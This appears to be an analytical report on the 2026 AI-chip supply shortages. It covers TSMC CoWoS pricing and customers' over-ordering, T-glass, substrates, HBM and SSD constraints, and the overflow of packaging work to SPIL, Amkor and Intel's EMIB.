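A 20% increase in the price of CoWoS would hardly shorten the queue, because few buyers in Nvidia's position would cancel an order over it. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.9% in the April quarter, so a product it sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. If $5 of that pays for CoWoS, the increase would add $1 to the cost and leave Nvidia with about $74.

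A fivefold increase in packaging prices would add $20 to Nvidia's costs per $100 of sales, still leaving it $55. But a company that spent $70 on the same product, including $14 for packaging, would lose money on every unit. Auctioning capacity would therefore hurt smaller chip designers most, which supports Wei's argument for restraint.

Google might do better if TSMC auctioned its capacity. Google is rich enough to bid against Nvidia, and its late order would matter less. Because TSMC holds prices down, a company cannot easily get capacity sooner by offering more, so an early reservation becomes more valuable. The company with the reservation also keeps much of the profit that TSMC chooses not to take.

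### Over-ordering

Low prices and long waits encourage customers to order too much. At its margins, Nvidia loses about $75 of profit on a $100 sale if it orders one unit too few, and at most the $25 production cost if it orders one too many. Under the standard rule, it should keep ordering as long as the next unit has more than a 25% chance of selling, while a company with a 50% margin should stop when the chance falls to 50%. Nvidia can therefore sensibly order more than it expects to sell, but a less profitable rival facing the same uncertainty should be more cautious.

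The rule works best for small mistakes. If Nvidia could not use, cancel or delay 10% of its $390 billion in commitments, it would have $39 billion of unwanted goods, nearly nine times the H20 charge. The danger is greatest in the later years. JRJ reported that Morgan Stanley's US analysts expected the four largest cloud companies to increase data-centre spending by about 60% in 2027 but only 12% in 2028. The bank's Asian team replied that spending on AI chips would continue to grow faster than data-centre spending as a whole.

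Rationing gives customers another reason to inflate their orders. Suppose three companies each need 100 wafers, and the supplier has 240 to divide in proportion to orders. If all three order 100, each gets 80. A company that orders 150 instead gets 103, and the other two get 69 each. If all three order 150, each gets 80 again, but the supplier now sees orders for 450 wafers when the real need is 300. A supplier that built enough capacity for 450 would leave a third of it idle.

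Binding commitments limit this behaviour because the customer may have to pay for what it orders. TSMC's checks on data-centre construction help too.

These checks would miss some kinds of excess. A half-built data centre shows that someone plans to install chips, but not that enough people will pay to use them. Nvidia also supports some of this construction. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in lease and power payments for data centres in Ohio that an OpenAI affiliate will rent and that will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. It has promised to rent computing capacity from some of the cloud companies that buy its chips, although that obligation shrinks as they find other customers. If TSMC counted such projects as evidence of demand for Nvidia's chips, it would partly be relying on Nvidia's own promises.

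Forecasts can be too high even when no one inflates them deliberately. Wei said that his customers' truths together were "not a truth". He thought they were doing their best to be accurate, but that a chief executive has to be aggressive. Three companies may each have good reasons to expect half of a market, but at least one of them will be wrong. TSMC has to judge how much to discount customers' forecasts before it spends money on new factories, and Wei admitted that its judgement might be wrong.

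## The materials and memory that also ran short

TrendForce listed five things besides wafers and CoWoS that Nvidia had booked early: T-glass, package substrates, circuit boards, HBM and solid-state drives. They come from different industries, and most of their makers had no more reason than TSMC to expect the AI boom. By late 2026, the leading producers of T-glass and HBM both said demand far exceeded what they could supply.

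### T-glass

Laminate makers soak T-glass cloth in resin and press it with copper foil. Substrate makers use these sheets as the stiff core of a package substrate. The glass limits how much the resin and copper expand when heated, since both expand much more than silicon.

Nittobo, the Japanese company that makes most of this cloth, sells a version that expands by 2.8 parts per million per degree, according to TrendForce. Silicon expands by about 2.6, and E-glass, the ordinary glass in circuit boards, by about 5.5. If soldering raises the temperature by 200 °C, a 100-millimetre strip of T-glass grows by about 0.06 millimetres and an E-glass strip of the same length by about 0.11.

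Small differences like this matter more as packages grow, because the height of a bend rises with the square of the width. A curve that lifts the edges of a 50-millimetre substrate by 0.05 millimetres lifts those of a 100-millimetre substrate by 0.2. TrendForce's *What Is Glass Fiber Fabric and Why Is T-Glass Critical* (2025) reported that substrate makers were doubling the T-glass in the core and adding layers to stiffen the board. Doubling both a substrate's area and the cloth per unit of area in its core quadruples the cloth it needs, so demand for cloth can rise much faster than the number of chips. Nittobo is developing a cloth that expands by only 2.0 parts per million, less than silicon, which helps to offset the expansion of the resin and copper.

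TrendForce estimates that Nittobo has about 90% of the T-glass market, a lead that is partly luck. 小島 (2026), in *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡､当初の5G向け拡大は目算外れるも､生産能力増強がAI需要で大当たり*, reports that the company expanded to supply 5G equipment and that demand fell short of its hopes, but AI then made the investment pay off. Nittobo sells directly to laminate makers, but Nvidia has approached it too. In Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*, Bilal Hachemi, who follows substrates at the research firm Yole, says he had never before seen Nvidia go directly to a supplier so far up this chain.

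A circuit-board executive told Nikkei that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026). If so, T-glass is unlikely to be the main component that Google secured too late.

Producing more T-glass requires new electric furnaces, which run at 1,600 to 1,700 °C and take years of investment and experience to scale up. The investment blogger Sean (2026), in *What Does Nittobo Do?*, considers new yarn furnaces the slowest step in Nittobo's expansion. Consistent with this view, Nittobo has hired a competitor, Nan Ya Plastics, to do some of its weaving, and is doubling yarn production in Taiwan so that it can ship yarn back to Japan.

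Nittobo's announced expansion runs to 2030:

| Date | Planned supply |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Nan Ya weaves 20% of Nittobo's special glass cloth |
| July 2027 | A new plant in Fukushima ships its first cloth |
| By March 2028 | Capacity in Taiwan reaches twice its 2025 level |
| Year to March 2029 | T-glass capacity reaches 3 times that of the year to March 2026 |
| Year to March 2030 | T-glass capacity reaches 3.6 times that of the year to March 2026 |

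The last and newest step needs another ¥20 billion (about $127 million), according to *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan* (Li, 2026).

On the day of its press release, TrendForce also published *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026), which forecast no easing of the shortage until mid-2027. The Fukushima date supports mid-2027 as the earliest possible time, but relief will probably come later, because cloth that leaves the plant in July still has to pass through a laminate maker, a substrate maker and a packaging line before anyone can sell a chip that contains it. In June, *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reported that the industry expected the shortage to last through 2027.

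The shortage could last even longer. Tripling capacity in three years means growing about 44% a year, but Morgan Stanley expected demand for CoWoS wafers to rise 94% in 2027 alone. Nittobo's president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said in August that "even this expansion will not be enough".

Rivals may fill part of the gap. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan Glass, Grace Fabric and several Chinese companies were trying to make comparable cloth, but low yields were keeping them from fully entering the market. In August, DIGITIMES reported that a second group of suppliers was forming around Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech. Their new lines will add useful supply only after yields improve and customers approve the cloth. Nippon Electric Glass plans to start mass production of glass fibre for AI servers in 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *AI伺服器帶動玻纖需求 日本電氣硝子2027年啟動量產* (2026).

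Tom's Hardware reported that T-glass prices have risen by 20% to 30%. The effect shows in Nittobo's *Consolidated Financial Results for the First Three Months* (2026), which cover April to June. Sales of electronic materials rose by ¥3.3 billion from a year earlier, and profit on them rose by ¥2.9 billion. Had Nittobo only sold more cloth at the old price, it would have spent much more of the extra revenue on production, so higher prices and a more profitable mix of products must explain most of the gain.

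In August Nittobo said it had largely finished raising T-glass prices and planned no further increases, though energy costs might change that. By November brokers expected it to raise prices again when new capacity opens, according to 中财网's *日东纺AI电子布量利双升 T布涨价在即* (2026).

### Package substrates and circuit boards

A substrate maker starts with the laminate core, drills holes through it and plates them with copper. It then covers both faces with an insulating film, burns tiny holes in the film with a laser, and adds a thin coat of copper. A light-sensitive layer marks out the wiring, plating thickens the copper along those lines, and an acid bath removes the thin copper between them. This makes one layer on each side, and the maker repeats the sequence until the board has enough wiring.

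Each layer added to a substrate takes another pass through the same machines. If a factory can make 100 substrates with seven layers on each side, it can make only about 70 with ten. If each substrate is also 50% larger in area, output falls to about 47. More layers mean more chances of a fault. At 98% yield per pass, ten passes leave about 82% of the substrates working, and a fault in the last pass wastes all the earlier work. Nvidia's move to Rubin makes both problems worse because, according to TrendForce, the GPU's substrate has grown in area and number of layers.

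The main makers of these substrates include Ibiden and Shinko in Japan, Unimicron, Kinsus and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan, and AT&S in Austria. Nearly all of them depend on Ajinomoto, a Japanese company better known for food seasoning, which has over 95% of the market for the insulating film, Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). James (2026) reports in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* that the company told customers in mainland China in August to expect less film.

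The T-glass shortage reaches substrate makers through the laminate makers. Laminate delivery times rose from the usual 8 to 10 weeks to more than 20, according to Tom's Hardware. In January, DIGITIMES (2026) reported that laminate makers had banned changes to orders. According to 小島, executives at Japan's large laminate makers were still telling investors in August that a lack of glass cloth was holding back sales. A substrate maker without cores to work on cannot raise output by adding shifts.

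Estimates of the gap are rough. The Borecraft post *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power* (2026) says Taiwanese substrate makers expected to be 10% to 20% short of T-glass in 2026. It puts the shortfall in high-end glass cloth at over 40% in the second half of the year. It also says AI and memory companies were signing multi-year substrate contracts. Kinsus reported rising prices and demand in March.

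AI companies can pay more than most buyers, so other buyers bear part of the shortage. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs expected T-glass to go first to the ABF substrates under AI chips. It expected makers of BT substrates, a thinner kind that carries phone and memory chips, to be short of T-glass by a double-digit percentage. Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for the glass cloth.

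By September there were signs that equipment was becoming as scarce as materials. *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* (Wu, 2026) describes a move from one shortage to the other, but *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) describes Unimicron's chairman, Sam Hsieh, as trying to secure both glass fibre and equipment. Equipment had probably joined glass cloth as a limit rather than replacing it, since laminate makers had complained about cloth only weeks earlier and Li reported a deepening shortage in November.

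New substrate factories will not ease the shortage soon. In February Ibiden planned to spend about ¥500 billion over three years, with production lines starting in stages from fiscal 2027, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Capital Investment for High-Performance IC Package Substrates* (2026). On 30 November it added ¥171.5 billion for GPU substrates at its Ono plant. Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026) puts the start of operations in the fiscal year beginning in April 2030. Ibiden evidently expects demand for large GPU substrates to last long after the present shortage.

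Circuit boards are larger and coarser. Their makers press many finished layers together at once, which far more companies can do. Their glass serves a different purpose, letting fast signals travel between chips without losing much energy. But Nittobo leads here too, with 60% to 70% of the market for NER-glass, one of the best grades. Rubin servers need more of it because Nvidia has replaced many internal cables with additional boards. Borecraft put delivery times for circuit boards at more than 20 weeks.

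### HBM

Only three companies make HBM in large volumes: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They start with wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and add copper vias through each die, like those in a silicon interposer. They grind the wafers thinner than a human hair, cut them into dies, and stack 8 or 12 of these on a base die. SK hynix solders the whole stack in one heating step and fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron place a film between the dies and press them together with heat.

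One bad joint can ruin an HBM stack, just as it can ruin a CoWoS package. The vias and the very wide connection to the processor also take up silicon that would otherwise store data. HBM therefore needs more wafer area per bit than ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2026 that it needed about three times as much, and that the ratio was approaching four with HBM4, the generation Rubin uses.

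SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM made up about 9% of DRAM demand in 2026, measured in bits. Because each bit of HBM needs three to four times the wafer area of a bit of ordinary DRAM, HBM would take up 22% to 28% of DRAM wafers. Each additional wafer of HBM displaces several times as many bits of ordinary memory as it adds, which helps explain why phones and PCs became more expensive.

The shortage of ordinary memory then raised prices so far that ordinary DRAM became about as profitable as HBM, or more so, because HBM sold under contracts signed earlier. Memory companies therefore had less reason to move wafers to HBM unless AI companies paid more. SemiAnalysis expected this tension to peak in the price negotiations for 2027. According to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026), SK hynix has since concluded its negotiations, but it did not disclose the price.

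SK hynix had long been the clear leader in HBM, but its lead narrowed in 2026. In March, SemiAnalysis judged that SK hynix and Samsung were both making better progress than Micron towards the speeds Nvidia wanted for HBM4. By October, the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken SK hynix in quarterly HBM revenue. SK hynix responded that its HBM4 yield was above target and that HBM4 would become its main HBM product in the fourth quarter.

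SK hynix also began selling its output much further ahead. In October 2025, it had virtually sold out of HBM, DRAM and flash memory through 2026, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). A year later, it told analysts that DRAM and HBM had effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Fourteen customers have signed long-term agreements, usually for five years, with deposits and an agreed price range.

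SK hynix's signed agreements cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest depends on purchases still under discussion, so "sold out" overstates how much is certain. Customers who expect rationing may also be asking for more than they need. Even so, a company seeking HBM now will find that one of the three makers has already committed much of its supply for those two years.

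Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that SK hynix expects memory to stay short through 2030. New factories take years to build, and denser manufacturing processes no longer raise output as much as they used to. SK hynix is also expanding cautiously, building factory shells early but opening the cleanrooms in stages and installing machines only as demand requires. Memory makers have lost a great deal of money in past gluts, and a shortage is very profitable for them. SK hynix's third-quarter operating profit was 80% of its revenue.

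The day before TrendForce's release, IDC (2026) called HBM the primary constraint on AI accelerators, with most capacity committed through 2026. SemiAnalysis, which had ranked 3nm wafers as the biggest constraint in March, named memory as the next big one.

### Solid-state drives

Solid-state drives (SSDs) store data on flash memory, which is slower and much cheaper than DRAM and keeps its contents without power. AI companies use SSDs to store training data and checkpoints, the copies of a model that engineers save during training in case something fails.

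Running models has created another use for flash. During a session, a model stores intermediate results from the text it has processed, known as the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. If the cache takes up 200 kilobytes per token (a word or part of one), a session of 100,000 tokens needs 20 gigabytes. Fourteen such sessions would nearly fill the 288 gigabytes of HBM on a Rubin GPU, leaving no room for the model itself. Moving the caches of idle sessions to flash frees HBM for active ones. AI agents make this more useful because their sessions are often idle while they wait for other programs.

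Flash makers are developing faster drives for these caches and denser ones for bulk storage. QLC, the denser type, stores 33% more data on each die than the common type, according to LEDinside's *AI to Reshape the Global Technology Landscape in 2026, Says TrendForce*. TrendForce expected QLC to reach 30% of the data-centre SSD market in 2026.

The same three memory companies, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, make much of the world's flash, along with Kioxia and SanDisk. Their new flash lines compete with DRAM and HBM for money and cleanroom space. By October 2025, SK hynix's flash had sold out a year ahead, as had its HBM.

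Contract prices for data-centre SSDs rose sharply in 2026. TrendForce (2026) put the combined revenue of the five largest brands at $37.59 billion in the second quarter, 103.6% more than in the first, and attributed the rise to larger shipments and higher contract prices. Factories cannot add much output in three months, but even if shipments had grown by 20%, the average price would have had to rise by about 70%.

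Forecasts for the whole memory industry suggest the same thing. IDC expected revenue to rise from $226 billion in 2025 to $594.7 billion in 2026. TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) forecast $706 billion. The forecasts differ by more than $100 billion, but production could not have grown nearly fast enough to explain either figure.

### Why a buyer needs every part at once

Economists use the term "complements" for parts that are useful only together. When they are needed in fixed proportions, the scarcest part limits output, so a buyer with CoWoS slots for 100 chips and HBM for 70 can ship only 70. To ship 80, it would need HBM for ten more chips but no more CoWoS slots.

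A company can therefore have more parts than a rival and still ship fewer accelerators. TrendForce's list has seven items, counting wafers and CoWoS. Suppose one company secures enough of all seven for 90 accelerators, while another secures enough of six for 100 but enough of the seventh for only 40. The second company has more parts in total, 640 sets to 630, but it ships only 40 accelerators to the first company's 90 and has to store or resell the leftover parts.

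The part in short supply may be cheap, which makes small suppliers unusually important. Nittobo aims to sell ¥77.8 billion (roughly $500 million) of electronic materials in the year to March 2027. Nvidia earned more than 200 times as much in a single quarter. If Nvidia already had everything else, it could pay many times the normal price for the missing cloth and still make a profit, so it is reasonable for a chip designer to negotiate with a cloth maker several steps up its supply chain.

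Uncertainty strengthens the case for booking everything early. If each of the seven items has a 90% chance of arriving on time, and the risks are independent, all seven arrive on time only 48% of the time. Raising each chance to 98% brings this to 87%. In practice the risks overlap, since a shortage of T-glass also causes a shortage of substrates. But a company that deals with shortages one at a time will keep losing time, because each new order goes to the back of a different queue.

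Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has claimed that the company avoided this problem, telling reporters that from copper to capacitors "everything is secured". SK hynix said on its October call that some customers wanted shorter stacks so that they could build more accelerators from the same supply of memory, which suggests that its customers were still short of HBM, at least. Media reports named Nvidia as one of those customers.

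The proportions are not completely fixed. With stacks of 8 dies instead of 12, a Rubin would use 64 memory dies rather than 96, so 9,600 dies would be enough for 150 GPUs instead of 100. Each GPU would have a third less memory, though SK hynix noted that the larger dies of the next generation, HBM4E, would make up much of the difference. Using shorter stacks is worthwhile only for a buyer that also has wafers, substrates and packaging for the 50 extra GPUs.

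## Where the overflow goes: SPIL, Amkor and Intel's EMIB

A company that has designed a 3nm chip for TSMC can't get the wafers anywhere else, but it has some choice about who packages the dies. TrendForce expected orders for the contractors SPIL and Amkor, and for the alternative methods EMIB and FOEB, to help ease the packaging shortage by 2027. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that by July the shortages at TSMC were pushing work to other foundries, packagers and testing companies. The contractors could help in 2026, but Intel had only just begun making the first large AI packages with its newest version of EMIB when the year ended.

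### Moving a step or changing the method

A customer that cannot get enough CoWoS from TSMC can keep its design and have a contractor do some packaging steps, or design the chip for another packaging method. Outsourcing helps sooner because the processor stays the same.

The last step, mounting the finished assembly on its substrate, is the easiest to move to contractors because the finest wiring is already complete and they have decades of experience soldering chips to substrates. The contractor still has to make trial packages and test them under heat and humidity before the customer approves them.

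Placing the dies and HBM on the interposer is more demanding, so it is harder to outsource. Another foundry can make the interposer, but the foundry needs its own masks and has to test the result.

Customers have to choose EMIB much earlier. A processor die for CoWoS has closely spaced contacts across its whole underside, because the entire die sits on an interposer. A die for EMIB needs them only where it overlaps a silicon bridge, and its other contacts are larger and farther apart. This affects the power supply and substrate design. A company could perhaps keep most of an existing chip and redraw only its upper layers, but it would have to pay for new masks and retest the signals, power and cooling.

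| Work to move | Alternatives to TSMC | What the customer has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Mounting on the substrate | ASE, SPIL, Amkor | Nothing in the chip, but it must approve the contractor |
| Placing dies and HBM on the interposer | ASE, SPIL, Amkor | Usually nothing in the chip, but approval takes longer |
| Making the interposer | UMC, GlobalFoundries | Interposer masks |
| FOEB instead of CoWoS | SPIL | Interposer layout, possibly the die's contacts |
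| EMIB instead of CoWoS | Intel, Amkor | The die's contacts, power supply and substrate |

Intel may also be doing some packaging work that needs no redesign. In August, 电子产品世界's *英特尔 EMIB‑T 技术推进势头强劲，台积电 CoWoS 产能紧张催生订单外溢* (2026) cited industry sources who said Intel's Malaysian plant had taken on some of TSMC's later packaging steps for customers the two companies share. If that is right, Intel was doing ordinary contract work for TSMC's customers before its own method for large accelerators was ready.

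### SPIL and ASE

SPIL belongs to ASE Technology Holding, the Taiwanese group that also owns ASE, the world's largest packaging contractor. The group was taking on CoWoS work well before TrendForce's April release. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that TSMC was outsourcing some products, mainly those with simpler wiring layers. Contractors had also begun placing chips on interposers, in addition to mounting finished assemblies on substrates.

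SPIL adds to CoWoS capacity only when it places the chips as well as mounting the resulting assembly on a substrate. If TSMC places the chips and SPIL only does the mounting, the wafer has still used TSMC's scarcest equipment.

Equipment suppliers cited in the same article expected ASE's CoWoS capacity to more than triple "by year-end", to between 20,000 and 25,000 wafers a month. That implies a starting level of at most about 8,000. The article appeared on 8 December 2025, and ASE could not have tripled its capacity in three weeks, so "year-end" almost certainly meant the end of 2026. TSMC's target for that date was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month, according to the article, so ASE would have 15% to 21% as much capacity as TSMC.

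FOEB (fan-out embedded bridge) is SPIL's own method for large packages. "Fan-out" means the wiring spreads from a die's closely packed contacts over a wider area. Like CoWoS-L, FOEB connects the dies through small silicon bridges in a moulded wiring layer, so it is a natural second source for a customer whose package is too large for a single silicon interposer. The customer still has to adapt its layout to SPIL's rules and repeat the reliability tests.

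ASE also sells FOCoS, which connects dies through fan-out wiring without a silicon interposer. *Advanced Packaging Technologies Powering the AI Chip Race* (Brown, 2026) reported in April that AMD and Broadcom were among its early customers and that volume production would start in Kaohsiung in the second half of the year. CoWoP, from SPIL and Nvidia, had no production date, so it is unlikely to relieve the present shortage.

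Server processors suit the contractors well. Morgan Stanley expected them to do most of the packaging for AMD's Venice in 2027. Venice has no HBM inside its package, so a packaging failure wastes less than with an accelerator. Sending these processors to SPIL or Amkor also leaves room on TSMC's lines for chips that are harder to outsource.

Customers are even committing to methods they have not finished testing. Brown reported that Powertech, a smaller Taiwanese contractor, had PiFO orders through 2027 from several US AI chip designers. PiFO uses glass and copper pillars instead of a silicon interposer, and full approval was not due until the end of 2026. Powertech claims that PiFO performs as well as CoWoS-L at about 30% lower cost, and it is investing NT$44.3 billion (about $1.4 billion) over three years to expand production. The orders suggest that customers cared at least as much about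 getting capacity as about the claimed saving.

### Amkor

Amkor is an American contractor with most of its factories in Asia. It takes CoWoS work, including some of Nvidia's, and makes EMIB packages for Intel. Brown reported that Intel had outsourced EMIB production to Amkor's plant in Songdo, South Korea, and that the companies planned more capacity in Arizona. Intel said in December that the Korean project was on schedule, according to 권 (2026) in *HBM 3사 검증 마친 인텔…AI 대응 첨단 패키징 강화*.

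Amkor was probably the largest outside supplier of CoWoS-type packaging in 2026, since DIGITIMES expected in November that the combined capacity of ASE and SPIL would overtake Amkor's for the first time in 2027. But Amkor's capacity may not all be available to TSMC's customers. If EMIB and CoWoS-type packages share cleanrooms, machines or staff in Songdo, making more of one could limit output of the other.

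Arizona is attractive because TSMC makes advanced wafers there. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese report, listed Amkor and the foundry UMC as beneficiaries of the overflow and noted that some Arizona wafers might still have to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. A nearby packaging plant would avoid that shipment and let customers say that their chips were both made and packaged in the United States. Amkor may not have this advantage for long, because TSMC plans its own advanced packaging plants in Arizona.

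### How EMIB connects the dies

EMIB stands for embedded multi-die interconnect bridge. Like CoWoS-L, it uses silicon only where dies need very fine wiring, but the silicon sits inside the package substrate, so there is no interposer.

1. Intel patterns fine wiring on a silicon wafer and cuts it into small bridges.
2. A substrate is built up layer by layer to just below its surface, and the maker cuts shallow cavities where neighbouring dies will meet.
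3. A machine glues a bridge into each cavity with its contacts facing up.
4. The maker covers the bridges with insulating film, opens tiny holes with a laser and plates them with copper to reach the contacts below.
5. Intel or Amkor places the processor dies and HBM stacks so that their edges overlap the bridges, then solders them in place and fills the gaps with resin.

The bridges carry signals between neighbouring dies. Other signals, and most of the power, go straight down through the substrate.

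The original bridge has no vertical wires, so it blocks the direct route for power to the part of the die above it. The current has to go around the bridge through thin copper near the surface. That adds resistance, and the voltage drops when the circuits suddenly need more current. The problem is worst for HBM, because its interface sits over the bridge and newer generations have more data lines switching at once.

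EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias to the bridge. Intel says they deliver power directly to the chips, which improves power efficiency. But the bridge then needs some of the deep etching and thinning that made silicon interposers slow to produce, though on much less silicon. Another version, EMIB-M, has built-in capacitors that steady the voltage and is already in mass production.

Suppose a package has 20 bridges, each with an area of one square centimetre. A wafer holds about 600 bridges, enough for 30 packages. The same wafer would hold only five interposers of 9.5 reticles. Intel therefore needs far fewer wafers to make large packages than TSMC would need to make the same number with full interposers.

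Intel still needs the substrates. Ignoring cutting losses, a panel of 515 by 510 millimetres holds 36 substrates 80 millimetres square, but only 16 that are 120 millimetres square. CoWoS packages of similar size also need large substrates, but EMIB substrates are harder to make because they have bridges inside. EMIB therefore relieves the shortage of interposers without reducing demand for T-glass.

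### Comparison with CoWoS-L

On 4 December 2026, Intel told reporters that it had started making the first packages about 120 millimetres square, holding nine reticles of silicon. *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026) reported that these contain 20 bridges, compared with 12 in an 80-millimetre package. Intel is aiming for more than 12 reticles in 2028 and eventually for packages 240 millimetres square with more than 200 bridges.

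| | EMIB-T | CoWoS-L |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the bridges | Inside the substrate | In a moulded interposer above the substrate |
| Size in production, late 2026 | 9 reticles, first batches | About 5.5 reticles, in volume |
| Target for 2028 | More than 12 reticles | 14 reticles |
| Wiring away from the bridges | Coarser substrate wiring | Finer interposer wiring |
| Reported yield | 90% | Above 98% |

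According to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026), Intel measures package size by the combined area of the processor and memory dies, while TSMC uses the area of the interposer. Blackwell has about 2.9 reticles of processor and memory silicon on an interposer estimated at 3.3 reticles. At the same ratio, Intel's nine reticles of silicon would need an interposer of about ten, so comparing the two companies' figures directly understates the size of Intel's package.

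At the December briefing, Intel said it was the only company to have started producing nine-reticle packages. Its first batches challenge Wei's belief that only TSMC could make packages of about five reticles, but they do not yet show that Intel can match TSMC's volume. *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Intel had also presented EMIB-T designs of more than ten reticles, with faster memory, at a packaging conference earlier in 2026.

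EMIB and CoWoS-L both have fine wiring within their bridges, so either can provide a wide connection between a processor and its memory. CoWoS-L also has fine wiring across the rest of the interposer, which gives designers more freedom to connect dies that are not next to each other. Designers using EMIB have to connect such dies with another bridge or the substrate's coarser wires. EMIB therefore suits layouts in which most of the heavy traffic passes between neighbouring dies, such as a processor and its HBM.

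EMIB and CoWoS-L both need large substrates, which tend to warp, but EMIB lacks the moulded interposer that absorbs some of the stress in CoWoS-L. EMIB's dies sit directly on the substrate, which expands more than they do, so even a slight bend can move the finest contacts out of line with the bridges.

EMIB should cost less because it avoids the interposer. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Chip Packaging Constraints Create an Opening for Intel’s EMIB Technology* (2026) presented EMIB-T as a cheaper alternative for smaller chip developers that could not get enough TSMC capacity. Brown more cautiously called EMIB cost-effective for certain designs.

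A lower yield could cancel the saving. At a 90% yield, a packager loses one package for every nine good ones, and at 98% it loses one for every 49. If each package contains $5,000 of dies and memory, and a failure destroys them all, the losses add about $560 to the cost of each good package at 90% and about $100 at 98%. EMIB would have to be about $450 cheaper per package to make up the difference.

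The published yields may not measure the same thing. *Intel's EMIB Hits 90% Yield as Analyst Signals Foundry Breakthrough* (Mujtaba) reported an analyst's estimate for EMIB in the spring, and *Intel offers bonuses to speed up Ohio fab construction* (Hess, 2026) reported 90% for EMIB-T in August. In December Intel said its substrate yield was above its year-end target, but did not give the figure. A substrate that fails before assembly costs far less than a finished package, because the packager has not yet attached any processors or HBM. If the 90% includes many such failures, the calculation above exaggerates EMIB's disadvantage.

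### Who has ordered EMIB

Microsoft is the clearest customer for EMIB. On 18 November 2026, Intel (2026) announced an expanded partnership in which Microsoft will use EMIB in chips it designs for its Azure cloud. The agreement also secures several years' supply of Intel's Xeon server processors, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, Intel boost partnership to advance Azure infrastructure*. The companies did not identify the chips or say how many packages Microsoft would buy.

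金融界's *微软与英特尔达成长期合作，Azure自研芯片将采用EMIB封装* (2026) noted that Microsoft's Maia 100 and 200 accelerators both used CoWoS-S. The compute dies of the Maia 300, released in October, use TSMC's N2P process, a version of 2nm. Microsoft could therefore buy processor wafers from TSMC and packaging from Intel, although the announcement did not say that the Maia line would use EMIB.

At the December briefing, Intel also named AWS and Cisco as customers for its advanced packaging. Intel did not say which of their products would use the packaging or whether they had chosen EMIB-T.

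The evidence for Google comes from outside the company. TrendForce reported that Google planned to use EMIB in its TPU v9 in 2027 and that Meta was considering it for its MTIA accelerators. Broadcom or MediaTek, which arrange production of Google's current chips, might place the TPU order and so appear as Intel's customer. Nvidia's interest is more speculative. In March, TrendForce's *Intel Ramps Up Advanced Packaging* (2026) described industry talk that Intel might package some of Nvidia's Feynman GPUs, the generation after Rubin.

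Intel became more confident in its statements to investors during the year but gave little information about quantity. In its *1Q2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company reported that its packaging backlog had grown. On its July call, Intel (2026) described interest in EMIB-T as very high and said the backlog for it was still growing. A backlog is better evidence than enquiries, but it can cover several years, and orders may change before production starts.

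At the December briefing, Intel said customers had more than 20 test projects under way and that one had finished a design for EMIB-T. It said large-scale production would begin in 2027, which is at the later end of the 2026 to 2027 range in which TrendForce had expected output to increase. Intel had also tested HBM from all three suppliers for the nine-reticle package. This should make it easier for customers to use whichever memory they can get, though they still have to test it in their own designs.

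Intel has shipped more than 150 million products using two older methods, EMIB-M and Foveros (its method for stacking dies). Many were Intel's own processors, in much smaller packages. This is useful evidence that Intel can run packaging lines at scale, but weaker evidence of how many 120-millimetre packages will work.

Intel's US advanced packaging site is in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, according to SemiWiki's *U.S.-based EMIB pitches to ease CoWoS bottlenecks*, but most of the expansion is in Penang, Malaysia. The Penang plant was 99% built by December, and Intel plans to spend about $2.7 billion over the following two years on its equipment and automation. TSMC planned to spend $6 billion to $13 billion in 2026 alone on packaging, testing, mask-making and related areas. Intel needs capacity for far fewer packages, but given these figures, Penang is unlikely to rival TSMC's output soon.

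### Why TSMC welcomes a rival

When Arthur Lai of the investment bank Macquarie asked about EMIB-T on TSMC's July call, Wei welcomed it as a way to sell more wafers, which make up most of TSMC's business.

When packaging is the limit, TSMC earns more if another company packages the chips it can't. Suppose TSMC earns $1,000 from wafers and $200 from packaging on each accelerator, and can make wafers for 120 accelerators but package only 100. It earns $120,000. If Intel packages another 15, TSMC can sell the wafers for those too, and earns $135,000. Intel gets the packaging revenue on those 15, which TSMC didn't have the capacity to earn.

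Outside packaging stops helping TSMC once it has enough of its own. If it could package all 120 itself and Intel took 15 of them, TSMC would lose $3,000 of packaging revenue and sell no extra wafers. Outside packaging also doesn't help if wafers are the tighter limit, because Intel would have no additional TSMC dies to package. Wei's welcome therefore made most sense in mid-2026, when he said packaging was limiting his customers' growth.

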